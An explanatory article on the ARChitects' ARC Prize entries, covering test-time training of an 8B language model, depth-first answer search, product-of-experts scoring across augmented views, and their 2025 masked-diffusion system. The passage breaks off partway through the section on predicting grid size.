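# The ARChitects: ARC Prize winners using test-time-trained language models

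## The ARC-AGI puzzles and the 2024 contest

The ARChitects are a machine-learning team, Daniel Franzen and Jan Disselhoff, who won ARC Prize 2024, an open contest in which computer programs solve puzzles made of small coloured grids. David Hartmann of the cloud-computing company Lambda co-wrote their papers. Their winning program was built around a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. The model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small for a language model. Chatbots ordinarily don't train while in use, but this model kept training during the contest, on the hidden puzzles it was about to answer. The program scored 53.5%. In the 2025 contest the team came second with a different kind of model.

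The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019 while he was a researcher at Google. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 because harder sets have followed it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

### The puzzles

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually about three, and a single rule turns the input grid of every pair into its output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids run from 1x1 to 30x30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. Here is an invented puzzle, smaller and easier than most, with digits for colours and 0 for the empty background:

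```
             input       output

Example 1    2 0 0       0 0 0
             0 0 1       0 0 0
             0 0 0       2 0 1

Example 2    0 4 0       0 0 0
             0 0 0       0 0 0
             3 0 0       3 4 0

Test         0 5 0 0
             0 0 0 7        ?
             6 0 0 0
             0 0 0 0
```

Every coloured cell drops to the bottom of its column, so the answer is three empty rows followed by 6 5 0 7. Most people would see this quickly, but a program can still fail because the test grid is larger than the grids in the two examples and none of its colours appear in them. A rule that depends on "three rows" or "colour 2" would not work here.

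A program gets two attempts at each test grid, and an attempt counts only if the size and every cell are right. Guessing is hopeless because even a four-by-four grid can be filled in 10<sup>16</sup> ways.

Chollet designed ARC around his view that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills from little experience. Researchers tended to measure AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games, but a developer can achieve high skill at a known task by building in knowledge or using enough practice data. High skill is therefore weak evidence of intelligence in this sense. Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, the rules draw on very basic notions such as objects and symmetry, and the puzzles that decide a contest stay secret, so practising on old puzzles should be of limited help.

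ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page lists 400 training puzzles, 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set, on which researchers measure their own systems, and 100 in the private evaluation set, which decided the contests up to 2024. In mid-2024 the organisers added a "semi-private" set of 100 for testing closed commercial models. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) cites a study in which the average person solved 60.2% of the public evaluation set, although 97.8% of the puzzles were each solved by at least one participant. ARC Prize's description of the puzzles as trivial for humans is therefore too strong.

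The puzzles remained hard for machines for years. The best score on the private set was 20% in 2020 and only 33% by early 2024, even though language models improved greatly at most other tasks in that time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, answering in a single attempt, scored 5% on the semi-private set, according to the results ARC Prize (2024) published at the end of the contest. However, the puzzles were never fully resistant to preparation. The organisers found that the 2020 teams had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, all by some form of brute-force search through possible programs. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that reasoning models have now nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1.

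### The rules in 2024

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize in June 2024 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, with more than a million dollars in prizes. Most of the money was for a Grand Prize that required a score of 85%, and nobody won it. Smaller prizes went to the best scores and the best papers.

Entrants uploaded a program, which had up to 12 hours on Kaggle's machines to answer the 100 private puzzles. It had no internet connection, so it could not use GPT-4 or any other model running elsewhere. A day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) defended these limits against complaints. It said that cutting off the internet made cheating harder, and that computing power was limited both because brute force shouldn't count as intelligence under Chollet's definition and because of what Kaggle could afford to host.

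The organisers describe the hardware as one Nvidia P100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind used to run neural networks, whereas the ARChitects report two Nvidia T4s. Both are probably right. ARC Prize's documentation for the 2026 contest lists these as alternative settings on Kaggle, and the same choice in 2024 would explain the difference. The choice mattered to the ARChitects because they designed their program around having two processors.

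Teams also had to publish their code to be eligible for a prize, and this rule ended up determining who won. Submissions closed on 10 November, and ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) set a deadline of 24 November for teams to release their solutions.

### Test-time training

Developers normally fix a language model's parameters after training, so whatever it needs to know about a new task has to come from the prompt. This is a drawback for ARC, because the only examples of a puzzle's rule are provided at test time.

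*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* defines test-time training as a temporary update of the model's parameters during inference (while the model is answering), based on a measure of error computed from the input itself. On an ARC puzzle, the program has no answer for the test grid but has the answers to the worked examples, so it can hide one and use it as an exercise. In the puzzle above, the model would see Example 1 in full along with the input of Example 2, and predict the output of Example 2. The program compares the prediction with the true grid and adjusts the parameters to make the true grid more probable. Two or three exercises are too few to learn much from, so the program creates more by augmentation, making changes that keep the rule intact, such as rotating every grid or swapping colours throughout. After this training, the model attempts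 the real test input.

Adjusting all 8 billion parameters this way would take far more memory than a contest machine has. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual way round this. Much of a language model consists of large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves each such matrix $W$ as it is and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the developer picks. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 64, $B$ and $A$ together have about 524,000, one thirty-second as many, and only those change during training. A higher rank allows more complex corrections but takes more memory and computation.

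Yu Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training in 2020. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who competed as MindsAI, brought it to ARC before the ARChitects used it there. An early version of MindsAI's system won the 2023 ARCathon, a predecessor of ARC Prize. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) reports how one of their models scored on the private set. The model scored 5 when it answered directly, 13 when it answered several augmented versions of each puzzle and took a vote, and 39 when test-time training was added.

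Results from Guillermo Barbadillo, another 2024 entrant who used a different model and different code, give some independent support for an effect of that size. He worked out the method from interviews MindsAI had given, and he reports in his *Solution Summary* that it also tripled the number of puzzles one of his models solved, from 11 to 33.

### The entry

Franzen and Disselhoff were at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz. Lambda let them use a server with eight H100s, which are much faster than Kaggle's processors. Each preliminary training run needed only one of the eight, so the server mainly helped them try many ideas quickly.

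In *The LLM ARChitect*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann report that Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B did best of the range of models they tested. Nvidia made this open model by cutting down a larger one. It was close to the limit of what a T4 with 16 gigabytes of memory could train, and the team got it to fit by using LoRA and storing each weight in 4 bits.

The team trained the model in two stages. The first took place before submission, at LoRA rank 256, and used three sources. Much of the data came from RE-ARC, a set of small programs that generate endless new examples for each of the 400 public training puzzles. Its creator, Michael Hodel, was on the rival MindsAI team in 2024. The team also used the public evaluation set and ConceptARC, a set of 176 similar puzzles about basic spatial and semantic concepts. Augmentation ensured that the model never trained on exactly the same example twice.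 Because the submitted model had trained on all 400 public evaluation puzzles, its score on the private set is the only uncontaminated measure of its performance. For its own experiments, the team kept other versions that had not trained on all of those puzzles.

The second stage ran on Kaggle, at rank 64, and used the worked examples of the hidden puzzles. Textbook test-time training makes a separate model for each puzzle, as Barbadillo's program did for all 100. The ARChitects' program instead divided the puzzles into two halves, one for each T4, and trained one model on each half for four epochs (passes through the data). Each model had therefore trained on the examples of many puzzles before it answered any of them, though never on test answers. The team also tried a further round of training on each puzzle separately, which raised the score slightly but not by enough to justify the time.

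The team estimated that this stage took about 5 hours and 20 minutes of the 12 hours. The program spent the rest answering the puzzles. For each one, it searched for every answer to which the model assigned a reasonably high probability, then submitted the two that scored best across several augmented versions of the puzzle.

### The result

The entry scored 53.5% on the private set in a contest with 1,430 teams. The next prizewinner, Barbadillo, scored 40%, or thirteen to fourteen fewer puzzles. ARC Prize also ran a secondary leaderboard that allowed internet access and roughly a thousand times the computing budget. The best system there, by Jeremy Berman, scored 53.6% on the semi-private set. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but an 8-billion-parameter model on two modest processors did about as well as programs that could use the largest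 commercial models.

MindsAI scored higher, with 55.5%, but chose not to publish its code, so the $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects. According to VoiceRank's summary of a later interview, Osman said the prize was too small to justify giving away the full system. Cole and Osman's own paper gives 58% as their best 2024 score. The ARChitects' paper lists them in second place because MindsAI was above them on the leaderboard when they wrote it. That paper was one of five runners-up for the contest's paper award and earned another $2,500.

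The ARChitects had one more run in progress when the contest closed. It scored 56.5%, above MindsAI's official result, but finished too late to count. The main change was adding ARC-Heavy, a large set of puzzles that Wen-Ding Li and colleagues had generated with language models.

| Training examples before submission | Submitted run | Late run |
|---|---|---|
| RE-ARC | 294,400 | 257,600 |
| Public evaluation set | 51,200 | 51,200 |
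| ConceptARC | 22,528 | 22,528 |
| ARC-Heavy | none | 200,000 |
| Score on the private set | 53.5% | 56.5% |

The three-point difference may not be due to ARC-Heavy, since it amounts to only about three puzzles and comes from one run of each kind. Barbadillo added synthetic puzzles from the same group to his own training data and saw no significant gain. That may be because his model was a sixteenth the size of the ARChitects', or the three points may be mostly luck.

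Cole and Osman's team now forms the research core of Tufa AI Labs in Zurich. Franzen and Disselhoff discussed their system there in early January 2025, on a filmed panel with the interviewer Tim Scarfe and Michael Hersche of IBM Research. Much of the discussion was about o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that had just scored far higher on ARC. Franzen argued that having models reason by writing in words is entirely the wrong approach, and that they should reason in a continuous space of concepts. Hersche replied that either way they would still lack a proper representation of the state of the problem. According to VoiceRank's summary of the panel, the probability that the model in Franzen and Disselhoff's entry assigns to a complete answer is a good guide to whether the answer is correct, because an ARC grid has far fewer valid continuations than a sentence of ordinary language.

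## How the winning system solves a puzzle

The team described its system more fully in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, which Franzen and colleagues presented in July 2025 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. *Boosting Performance on ARC is a Matter of Perspective*, a preprint by Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), explains the same version step by step. This version follows the same plan as the contest entry, but the team trained it on less data, retrained it for each puzzle separately, and tested it on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. The team used an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs.

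### From grid to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. The model's original vocabulary had more than 120,000 tokens, including tokens for some groups of two or three digits. A row such as 0 0 0 5 might become one token for 000 and another for 5, while the row beneath it splits differently. The model would then have to work out which cells lie above which.

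The team therefore cut the vocabulary to 64 tokens and gave every cell its own. Ten digits stand for the colours. The letters I and O mark the start of an input and an output grid, a line break ends each row, and three more tokens mark the beginning of the text, the end of an output and padding. In this scheme, the first example of the falling-cells puzzle from the previous section looks roughly like this, with an end marker after it:

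```
I200
001
000
O000
000
201
```

That is 27 tokens. A puzzle with three examples and a test pair, all on 30x30 grids, needs about 7,500, so in 2024 the team considered only models that could handle at least 8,000. The smaller vocabulary also saves memory, because a language model stores a long list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary.

The other 48 tokens are letters of the alphabet, which the program puts in front of each puzzle. They carry no information but slightly improved the results. The team guesses that the model learned to use them as a buffer for intermediate computation. In 2024 the team also tried adding tokens between each input and its output, to allow more computation before the first cell of the answer, but could not tell whether these helped.

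### Several views of one puzzle

The system uses three kinds of augmentation. It can rotate or mirror all the grids, which gives eight orientations including the original. It can also swap colours throughout the puzzle and change the order of the examples. For a puzzle with three examples, these changes combine to give more than 170 million versions.

The rule itself may look different afterwards. If we flip the falling-cells puzzle along its diagonal, so that rows become columns, the coloured cells slide to the right edge instead of dropping to the bottom. But they do so in every grid, so the examples still determine the answer, and flipping that answer back solves the original puzzle. In symbols, if $\phi$ is an augmentation, $p$ a puzzle and $s$ a possible answer, the team assumes that

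$$P(s \mid p) = P(\phi(s) \mid \phi(p))$$

where $P$ is the true probability that $s$ is correct.

A perfect solver would satisfy this equation, but a language model doesn't, because it processes a grid as a single line of text. Neighbours in a row are adjacent tokens, but in a 30-wide grid a cell is 31 tokens away from the one below it. Franzen and colleagues observed in their 2024 report that answers with important vertical lines often received low probabilities, and that the same puzzles became much easier once transposed. The falling-cells puzzle should be easier when transposed too, since each row of the answer then depends only on the same row of the input.

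Earlier ARC entrants used augmentation mostly to make more training data. The ARChitects use it during training, when the model generates answers, and when the program chooses between them.

### Training, then training on the puzzle

In the first stage of training, the paper's version uses only RE-ARC, without the public evaluation puzzles and ConceptARC used in the contest entry. The team wanted to avoid what it calls conceptual leakage, where the model happens to learn the idea behind a test puzzle from a training puzzle.

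RE-ARC carries less of that risk because its generators make new examples of the public training puzzles, not new puzzles. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) describes these generators, which are typically about 40 lines long. Each one randomises grid sizes, colours and objects wherever the puzzle's rule permits, and can produce at least 10,000 different examples. A second program for each puzzle applies the rule to the input, and Hodel keeps an example only if the two programs agree on the output. The examples vary more than the originals, and some are much harder.

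During training, the model reads a whole puzzle but learns only from its predictions of output grids. The team excluded the first output from these predictions because nobody can infer a rule before seeing an example. This stage took 98 hours on one H100 GPU.

Test-time training then starts again from this model for each puzzle. It runs for 64 steps, each on one augmented version of the worked examples, and adjusts LoRA matrices of rank 32. The training takes 51 seconds on average.

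The contest entry had instead trained one model on half of the hidden puzzles at once. There is some evidence that training separately on each puzzle is better. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* reports an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model on 80 puzzles. When Akyürek and colleagues replaced the separate LoRA matrices for each puzzle with a shared set, the model solved 7 fewer puzzles, a 24% drop. They suggest that because ARC puzzles all look alike in format, training on them together changes the shared matrices in conflicting ways. When they instead removed the rotations and other transformations from test-time training, the model solved 16 fewer, a 55% drop.

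It is less clear how much training each puzzle needs. The ARChitects found that changing the settings made only a marginal difference. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) tested two other kinds of ARC model at five levels of pretraining and four of test-time training. More test-time training raised the score in every setting. Both results could be right, because the models are very different and 64 steps may already be enough for a large pretrained one.

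### Searching for answers

At each step, a language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and a program has to turn these probabilities into complete answers. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It produces only one answer, and a single wrong token with a high probability can lead to an answer that is improbable as a whole. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, so it can return the same answer repeatedly, and an answer with a probability of 10% may take many slow attempts to appear.

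The ARChitects use a depth-first search (DFS) that finds every answer above a chosen probability $T$. Here is an invented case with $T$ = 9%, where the model has only two cells left to write:

```
First cell        Second cell        Both cells

0       0.50      0       0.40       0.200    keep
                  5       0.35       0.175    keep
                  7       0.15       0.075    drop
                  others  0.10       0.050    drop

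6       0.45      5       0.90       0.405    keep
                  others  0.10       0.045    drop

others  0.05      (not explored)     0.050    drop
```

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each further token multiplies it by at most 1, so once a branch falls below 9%, every answer on it will also be below 9%, and the program drops the branch. The search above returns three answers, the most probable of which is 6 5 at 40.5%. Greedy decoding would have started with 0, the most likely value for the first cell, and ended with 0 0 at 20%.

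Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, at most 11 can exceed 9%. The program runs the search on 16 views of each puzzle, using every orientation twice with different colours and example orders, so it could find up to 176 answers. After it reverses these changes and merges duplicates, only 9.3 answers per puzzle remain on average.

A threshold of 9% is strict for a large grid. A 30x30 answer has over 900 tokens, so it passes only if the model gives them a geometric mean probability of at least about 99.7%. The search is practical because a well-trained model puts nearly all the probability on one option for most cells, and the tree branches only at the few cells where it doesn't.

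Two other features reduce the computation and memory the search needs. The search is depth-first, meaning that the program follows one branch to its end before it backs up to the next, so it holds only one path in memory and can reuse the computation for the part that two answers share. The program also starts each view after the first with the best answer found so far. A language model has to write an answer token by token but can compute the probabilities of a finished one in a single pass, so the program evaluates this answer first and then looks for alternatives.

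Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a similar search for machine translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Their search raised the threshold whenever it found a more probable translation, so it ended with the most probable one. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation was empty. Ordinary decoding had hidden the problem because it failed to find the most probable output. An empty grid is less likely in ARC, where the examples usually make the size of the answer clear, but the result is a good reason not to submit the most probable answer from one view automatically.

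### Choosing between the answers

The program now has to pick two answers from its list. It creates 16 new views of the puzzle, transforms every candidate to match, and has the same model compute the candidate's probability in each view. The score is the product:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{j=1}^{16} \hat P(\phi_j(s) \mid \phi_j(p))$$

Here $\hat P$ is the model's probability and $\phi_j$ is the augmentation that creates view $j$. The system submits the two highest-scoring candidates as its two attempts.

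An invented case with three views shows how this differs from taking an average:

| Candidate | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| Right answer | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.015 |

The average puts the wrong answer first because two views rate it highly. The product puts the right one first, by a factor of five, because the wrong answer is almost impossible in the third view. (With two attempts the program could submit both, but usually it has more than two candidates.)

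This pattern is plausible for ARC because a correct answer follows from the rule in any orientation of the grid, while a wrong one may look good only in a particular reading order. In an example from the 2024 report, a misplaced line in a candidate barely affects the probabilities when the grid is transposed, but stands out when it is rotated by 180 degrees.

Other teams relied on voting. Cole and Osman took the most frequent answer, reasoning that a puzzle has many possible wrong answers but only one right one. Akyürek and colleagues voted in two rounds, first within each transformation and then across them. A vote counts only how often the model produced an answer, while the product also uses the views in which the model produced something else, and these can show that an answer is bad. In the table above, voting with the first two views would have selected the wrong answer.

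On the 400 public puzzles, the team compared four ways of combining the probabilities, with the same candidates each time:

| Score of a candidate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Highest probability in any view | 63.5% |
| Sum over the views | 66.6% |
| Lowest probability in any view | 68.8% |
| Product over the views | 71.6% |

Ranking by the sum gives the same order as ranking by the average. Ranking by the lowest probability alone does better, which suggests that views are mainly useful for exposing wrong answers. Ranking by the product worked best with every search method the team tried.

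### The theorem behind the product

The name "product of experts" comes from Hinton's *Products of Experts* (1999), where the experts are separate models. Hinton argued that averaging predictions makes them vaguer, while multiplying them makes them sharper because any expert can rule out what violates its own constraint. The ARChitects use only one model and treat its 16 views as the experts.

They also give a theorem. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when a model's probabilities match the true ones and grows as they come apart:

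$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_s P(s) \log \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

Write $\hat P_j$ for the probabilities in view $j$ of $m$ views. The ensemble is their geometric mean, which ranks answers exactly as the product does:

$$\overline{P}(s) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{j=1}^{m} \hat P_j(s)^{1/m}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \overline{P}) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat P_j) + \log Z, \qquad \log Z \le 0$$

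The equation follows from taking the logarithm of $\overline{P}$, which turns the product into an average. $Z$ is at most 1 because a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and the ordinary means of the views' probabilities add up to 1. The ensemble's error is therefore never greater than the views' average error, and it is smaller whenever the views disagree.

Suppose a puzzle has two possible answers, and the right one gets a probability of 0.9 in one view and 0.2 in another. The errors are 0.11 and 1.61, which average 0.86. The geometric mean gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, for an error of 0.51. This is lower than the average error but much higher than the better view's error. The theorem guarantees only that the combined error is no higher than the average.

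The theorem also doesn't guarantee a correct choice. If the second view assigns the right answer a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the ensemble assigns it only 0.41 and picks the wrong answer, although the first view alone would have picked the right one. The ensemble's error is still below the average error of the two views, as the theorem guarantees.

The theorem doesn't favour multiplying over averaging either. Heskes proved the same equation before Hinton's paper, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, and noted that a plain average of the probabilities also does at least as well as the average expert. He also named a drawback of the product: if one expert gives an answer zero probability, the product is zero, however likely the other experts rate it. A tiny probability can also make a right answer lose. For example, a right answer with probabilities of 0.9,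 0.9 and 0.0001 loses to a wrong one with 0.05 in all three views. The main argument for the product is therefore its five-point lead over the sum in the team's experiment.

### Scores, running time and cost

The team added the parts one at a time and measured the score on the 400 public puzzles after each step, for the 8-billion-parameter model and for a smaller one, Llama-3.2-3B:

| System | 3B model | 8B model |
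|---|---|---|
| First-stage training only, two random samples | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| + test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| + one answer from each of 16 views | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| + product scoring | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + DFS | 61.4% | 71.6% |

Before product scoring was added, the program ranked each answer by its probability in the view that produced it and submitted the top two. For the 8B model, test-time training added 26 points, the 16 views added 18, and product scoring and DFS together added 9. These gains were measured on public puzzles, so they are not comparable with the contest entry's score of 53.5% on the private set.

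DFS adds few points over greedy decoding, and its advantage over the other search methods is mostly speed. All the runs below used the 8B model, 16 views and product scoring. Total time includes test-time training and covers all 400 puzzles.

| Search method | Right answer found | Candidates per puzzle | Solved | Memory | Total time (h:mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 70.8% | 6.7 | 67.6% | 7.0 GB | 18:52 |
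| Random, 4 samples per view | 77.3% | 17.6 | 70.8% | 7.0 GB | 58:55 |
| Beam search, 4 beams | 79.0% | 34.7 | 71.6% | 14.0 GB | 71:39 |
| DFS, T = 20% | 73.5% | 4.9 | 70.0% | 7.3 GB | 14:12 |
| DFS, T = 9% | 76.0% | 9.3 | 71.6% | 7.3 GB | 20:50 |
| DFS, T = 0.5% | 83.5% | 84.7 | 71.8% | 7.3 GB | 134:43 |

Beam search extends a fixed number of partial answers at once, four in this case. It solved as many puzzles as DFS but took more than three times as long and used twice the memory, because it keeps extending four answers even when three have little chance of being right. The comparison is a little unfair because the fast software library the team used for the other methods doesn't support beam search. However, much of the extra time went into scoring beam search's many wrong candidates, and a faster search would not shorten that step.

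Lowering the threshold helps the program find more right answers but makes it worse at choosing them. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), a paper on a later ARC system that votes over about 880 views, distinguishes coverage (whether the right answer is among the candidates) from selection (whether the program ranks it high enough). At $T$ = 9%, the ARChitects' program covered 76.0% of the puzzles and chose correctly in 94% of those. At 0.5%, it covered 83.5% but chose correctly in only 86% of those. The lower threshold took more than six times as long and solved about one more puzzle. Franzen and colleagues conclude that models are better at judging ARC answers than at generating them, but with 85 candidates to judge, the judging becomes the bottleneck. On Kaggle, the team had found that thresholds of up to 20% saved time and worked better than the low ones that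 did best on public puzzles.

At $T$ = 9%, the 20 hours and 50 minutes average just over three minutes a puzzle: 51 seconds of test-time training, 86 seconds of search, and about 50 seconds of scoring. The team assumed a price of $0.36 an hour for an RTX 4090, so the full run cost $7.50, or 1.9 cents a puzzle. That excludes the one-time cost of 98 hours of first-stage training. By the team's figures, OpenAI's o3 solved 82.8% of the same set at about $17 a puzzle, roughly 900 times the cost.

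## The 2025 entry on the harder ARC-AGI-2

For its 2025 contest, ARC Prize switched to a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. The format is the same as before, but the rules are more involved. Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, give examples of what the new puzzles require:

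- **Several rules at once.** The solver crops the grid to a frame, rescales the coloured shapes and fits each one into the hole that matches it.
- **Steps that depend on earlier steps.** The solver places objects one after another, and each position depends on where the last object went.
- **Rules that depend on context.** The solver stacks shapes on the left or the right, depending on the colour of their outlines.
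- **Symbols.** A coloured rectangle with three holes means that every shape with three holes should take that colour.

The falling-cells puzzle has one rule, which doesn't depend on context. In an ARC-AGI-2 version, the cells might fall towards whichever edge has a red marker and change colour when they land on each other.

The organisers tested the puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept a puzzle in the evaluation sets only if at least two people solved it. The puzzles are still not trivial for individuals, who solved 66% of the test grids they attempted.

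The 2024 ARChitects system, unchanged, scored 56.0% on the ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set and 2.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set, or about three of 120 puzzles. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the latter at its medium setting. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise, so neither score is evidence that the system was better than the winner of the 2020 contest, which scored 1.6%.

The 2.5% probably understates what the old method could do on the contest's hardware. Programs now had 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 GPUs to answer 240 puzzles, or 12 GPU-minutes per puzzle. Guillermo Barbadillo, a returning competitor, adapted the ARChitects' published code to four GPUs and scored 7%, as he reports in *Iteration 1. Architects baseline* (2025). He guessed that the gain came from training four models on a quarter of the puzzles each, instead of two on half each. When he trained a separate model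 for every puzzle, his score rose to 11.94%, and in April 2025 he became the first entrant to pass 10%.

These scores are from the public leaderboard, which used 120 semi-private puzzles. Another 120 private puzzles decided the contest, and nobody saw a score on them until the end. ARC Prize also required teams to share their code before learning their final score. In 2024, MindsAI knew it was in first place when it decided not to share its code.

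### Improving the old system

The ARChitects spent the first half of the contest working on their 2024 system. They started with the model from their late 2024 run, which was better than the one they had published. Like Barbadillo, they switched to training on each puzzle separately. They then made the program faster and used the time they saved to consider more answers.

Speculative decoding made the search for answers 4.7 times faster. The program used a simple rule to guess the next 16 to 32 tokens, and the model checked them all in a single pass. This works well when much of a grid is easy to predict. The speedup let the team lower the probability cutoff of its depth-first search from 17% to 7%, which raised the maximum number of answers per view from 5 to 14.

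The new program had more candidates to score, but it scored them 5.8 times faster because it processed the examples and test input only once per view and stored the result. The 2024 program had processed them again for each candidate. The team used the time saved to increase the number of views in the product-of-experts score from 8 to 32.

The improved system briefly led the leaderboard on 21 July and reached 16.94% on 11 August, but it is hard to say which change helped most. Barbadillo also tried a lower cutoff, with inconclusive results. *Iteration 3. Ideal test-time training setup* (2025) reports that he submitted one configuration five times with different random seeds and got scores up to 3.5 points apart. He thought this probably invalidated his earlier comparisons between settings.

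### Why the team changed models

By then the team had decided that this approach would not be enough. An autoregressive model writes the grid from the top left and can't revise what it has written. *Hacking Diffusion into Qwen3 for the ARC Challenge* (2025), whose author was replicating the 2024 system, compares this to "a typewriter with no backspace". This matters most when the whole answer has to fit together. If a puzzle requires placing ten pieces in order, and the last piece ends up in the top row, the model has to work out the other nine before it writes its first row.

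Depth-first search and product-of-experts scoring only partly help, because neither can repair an almost correct answer. The team found particular difficulty with puzzles that require fitting pieces together or simulating a process, and with diagonal lines. Augmentation doesn't help much with diagonals, because a quarter turn makes a vertical line horizontal but leaves a diagonal line diagonal.

The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that autoregressive models had reached their limit on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC, the team that won the contest, built on the ARChitects' 2024 system.

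### A model that can fill in any cell

The new system used LLaDA-8B, an open masked diffusion model about the same size as the old one. During training, the program replaced a random share of the cells in the output grids with a mask token, and the model learned to predict the hidden cells. It could use visible cells on every side, not just those earlier in the text. The program hid cells in several of a puzzle's output grids at once, which sped up training, but always left at least one output grid fully visible so that the model could infer the rule.

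The team also changed how the model represents position. Most language models number their tokens in a single line, and many encode these numbers with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates parts of a token's internal vector by angles proportional to its position. When the model compares two tokens, the result then depends on the distance between them. The team adapted a two-dimensional variant called Golden Gate RoPE. Each part of the vector has its own direction $\theta$ across the grid, and a cell in column $x$ and row $y$ gets the angle

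$$\omega\,(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)$$

where $\omega$ sets how quickly the angle changes with distance. A simpler two-dimensional encoding uses only the horizontal and vertical directions. With more directions, the model can also represent diagonals directly. At $\theta$ = 135°, for example, all the cells on a diagonal running down and to the right would have the same angle.

The first stage of training used RE-ARC, ARC-Heavy, ConceptARC, another generated set called ARC-GEN-100K, and the public puzzles of both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It ran for 175,000 steps of eight examples each, at LoRA rank 512, and took 39 hours on eight H100s. That is about three times the computation of the system in the team's ICML paper. On Kaggle, the program trained a separate copy of the model on each puzzle's worked examples for 128 steps at rank 32, with a new random augmentation at every step.

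### The refinement loop

A masked diffusion model usually starts from a fully masked answer and predicts every cell. The program keeps some of the predictions, masks the other cells again and reruns the model, so each cell in the new input is either a definite colour or a mask. If the model gave a cell a 60% chance of being blue and a 40% chance of being red, the next input contains either blue or a mask for that cell.

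The team found that the program doesn't have to choose. Inside the model, every token is a vector, and vectors can be mixed. The program can therefore put a blend of 60% blue and 40% red into the cell. It also adds the mask vector on top, so the input for cell $i$ is

$$x_i = e_{\text{mask}} + \sum_c w_{i,c}\, e_c$$

where $e_c$ is the vector for colour $c$ and $w_{i,c}$ is the weight that the model gave that colour in the previous step, after rescaling. The full loop works like this:

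1. Start with a grid in which every cell contains only the mask.
2. Have the model predict weights for the colours in every cell.
3. Rescale the weights and add the mask to every cell.
4. Apply a new random augmentation to the puzzle and feed the prediction back in.
5. Repeat for 51 steps, then start again from a blank grid for another 51.
6. Count how often each complete grid appeared over the 102 steps, and submit the two most frequent.

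Here is an invented case from the falling-cells puzzle, where the 5 has to end up at the bottom of its column and nowhere else. The table gives the weight on colour 5 in two cells of that column:

| Cell | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Bottom | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

At first, the model's predictions for both cells are uncertain. The second step takes these predictions as input. Because the prediction for the bottom cell favors 5, a 5 at the top becomes less likely, and the two predictions become consistent. An autoregressive model would have to choose a value for the top cell before predicting the bottom one.

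The team suggests that the added mask helps because the model learned in training to treat a mask as a sign that a cell needs improvement. Masking every cell would then prompt the model to improve the whole grid while it can still see its previous prediction. This explanation is a guess, and the model had never trained on blended colours or on its own predictions. The loop was unstable without careful rescaling. On hard puzzles it often flipped between two or more answers, so the program counted how often it reached each answer instead of submitting the last grid.

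The team discovered the mask trick five days before the deadline. It had also been developing another version of the loop, which turned each prediction back into definite colours and added random noise. That version solved some different puzzles when it ran for longer, but the contest's time limit favoured the mask trick, which needed fewer steps.

ARC Prize (2025) credits the entry with "perspective-based scoring", which sounds like the product-of-experts method from 2024. The team says it selected answers by counting visits, which is closer to the voting that other teams used in 2024. The organisers' phrase is partly right, because every step used a different view of the puzzle. The team also tried comparing each candidate with the model's final prediction, which worked about as well.

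### From an expected 26% to 16.53%

An autoregressive model sets the size of the output grid as it writes, by ending each row and then the grid, but the diffusion model must be given the size before it starts. The team therefore trained a second copy of LLaDA to predict the grid's right and bottom edges.

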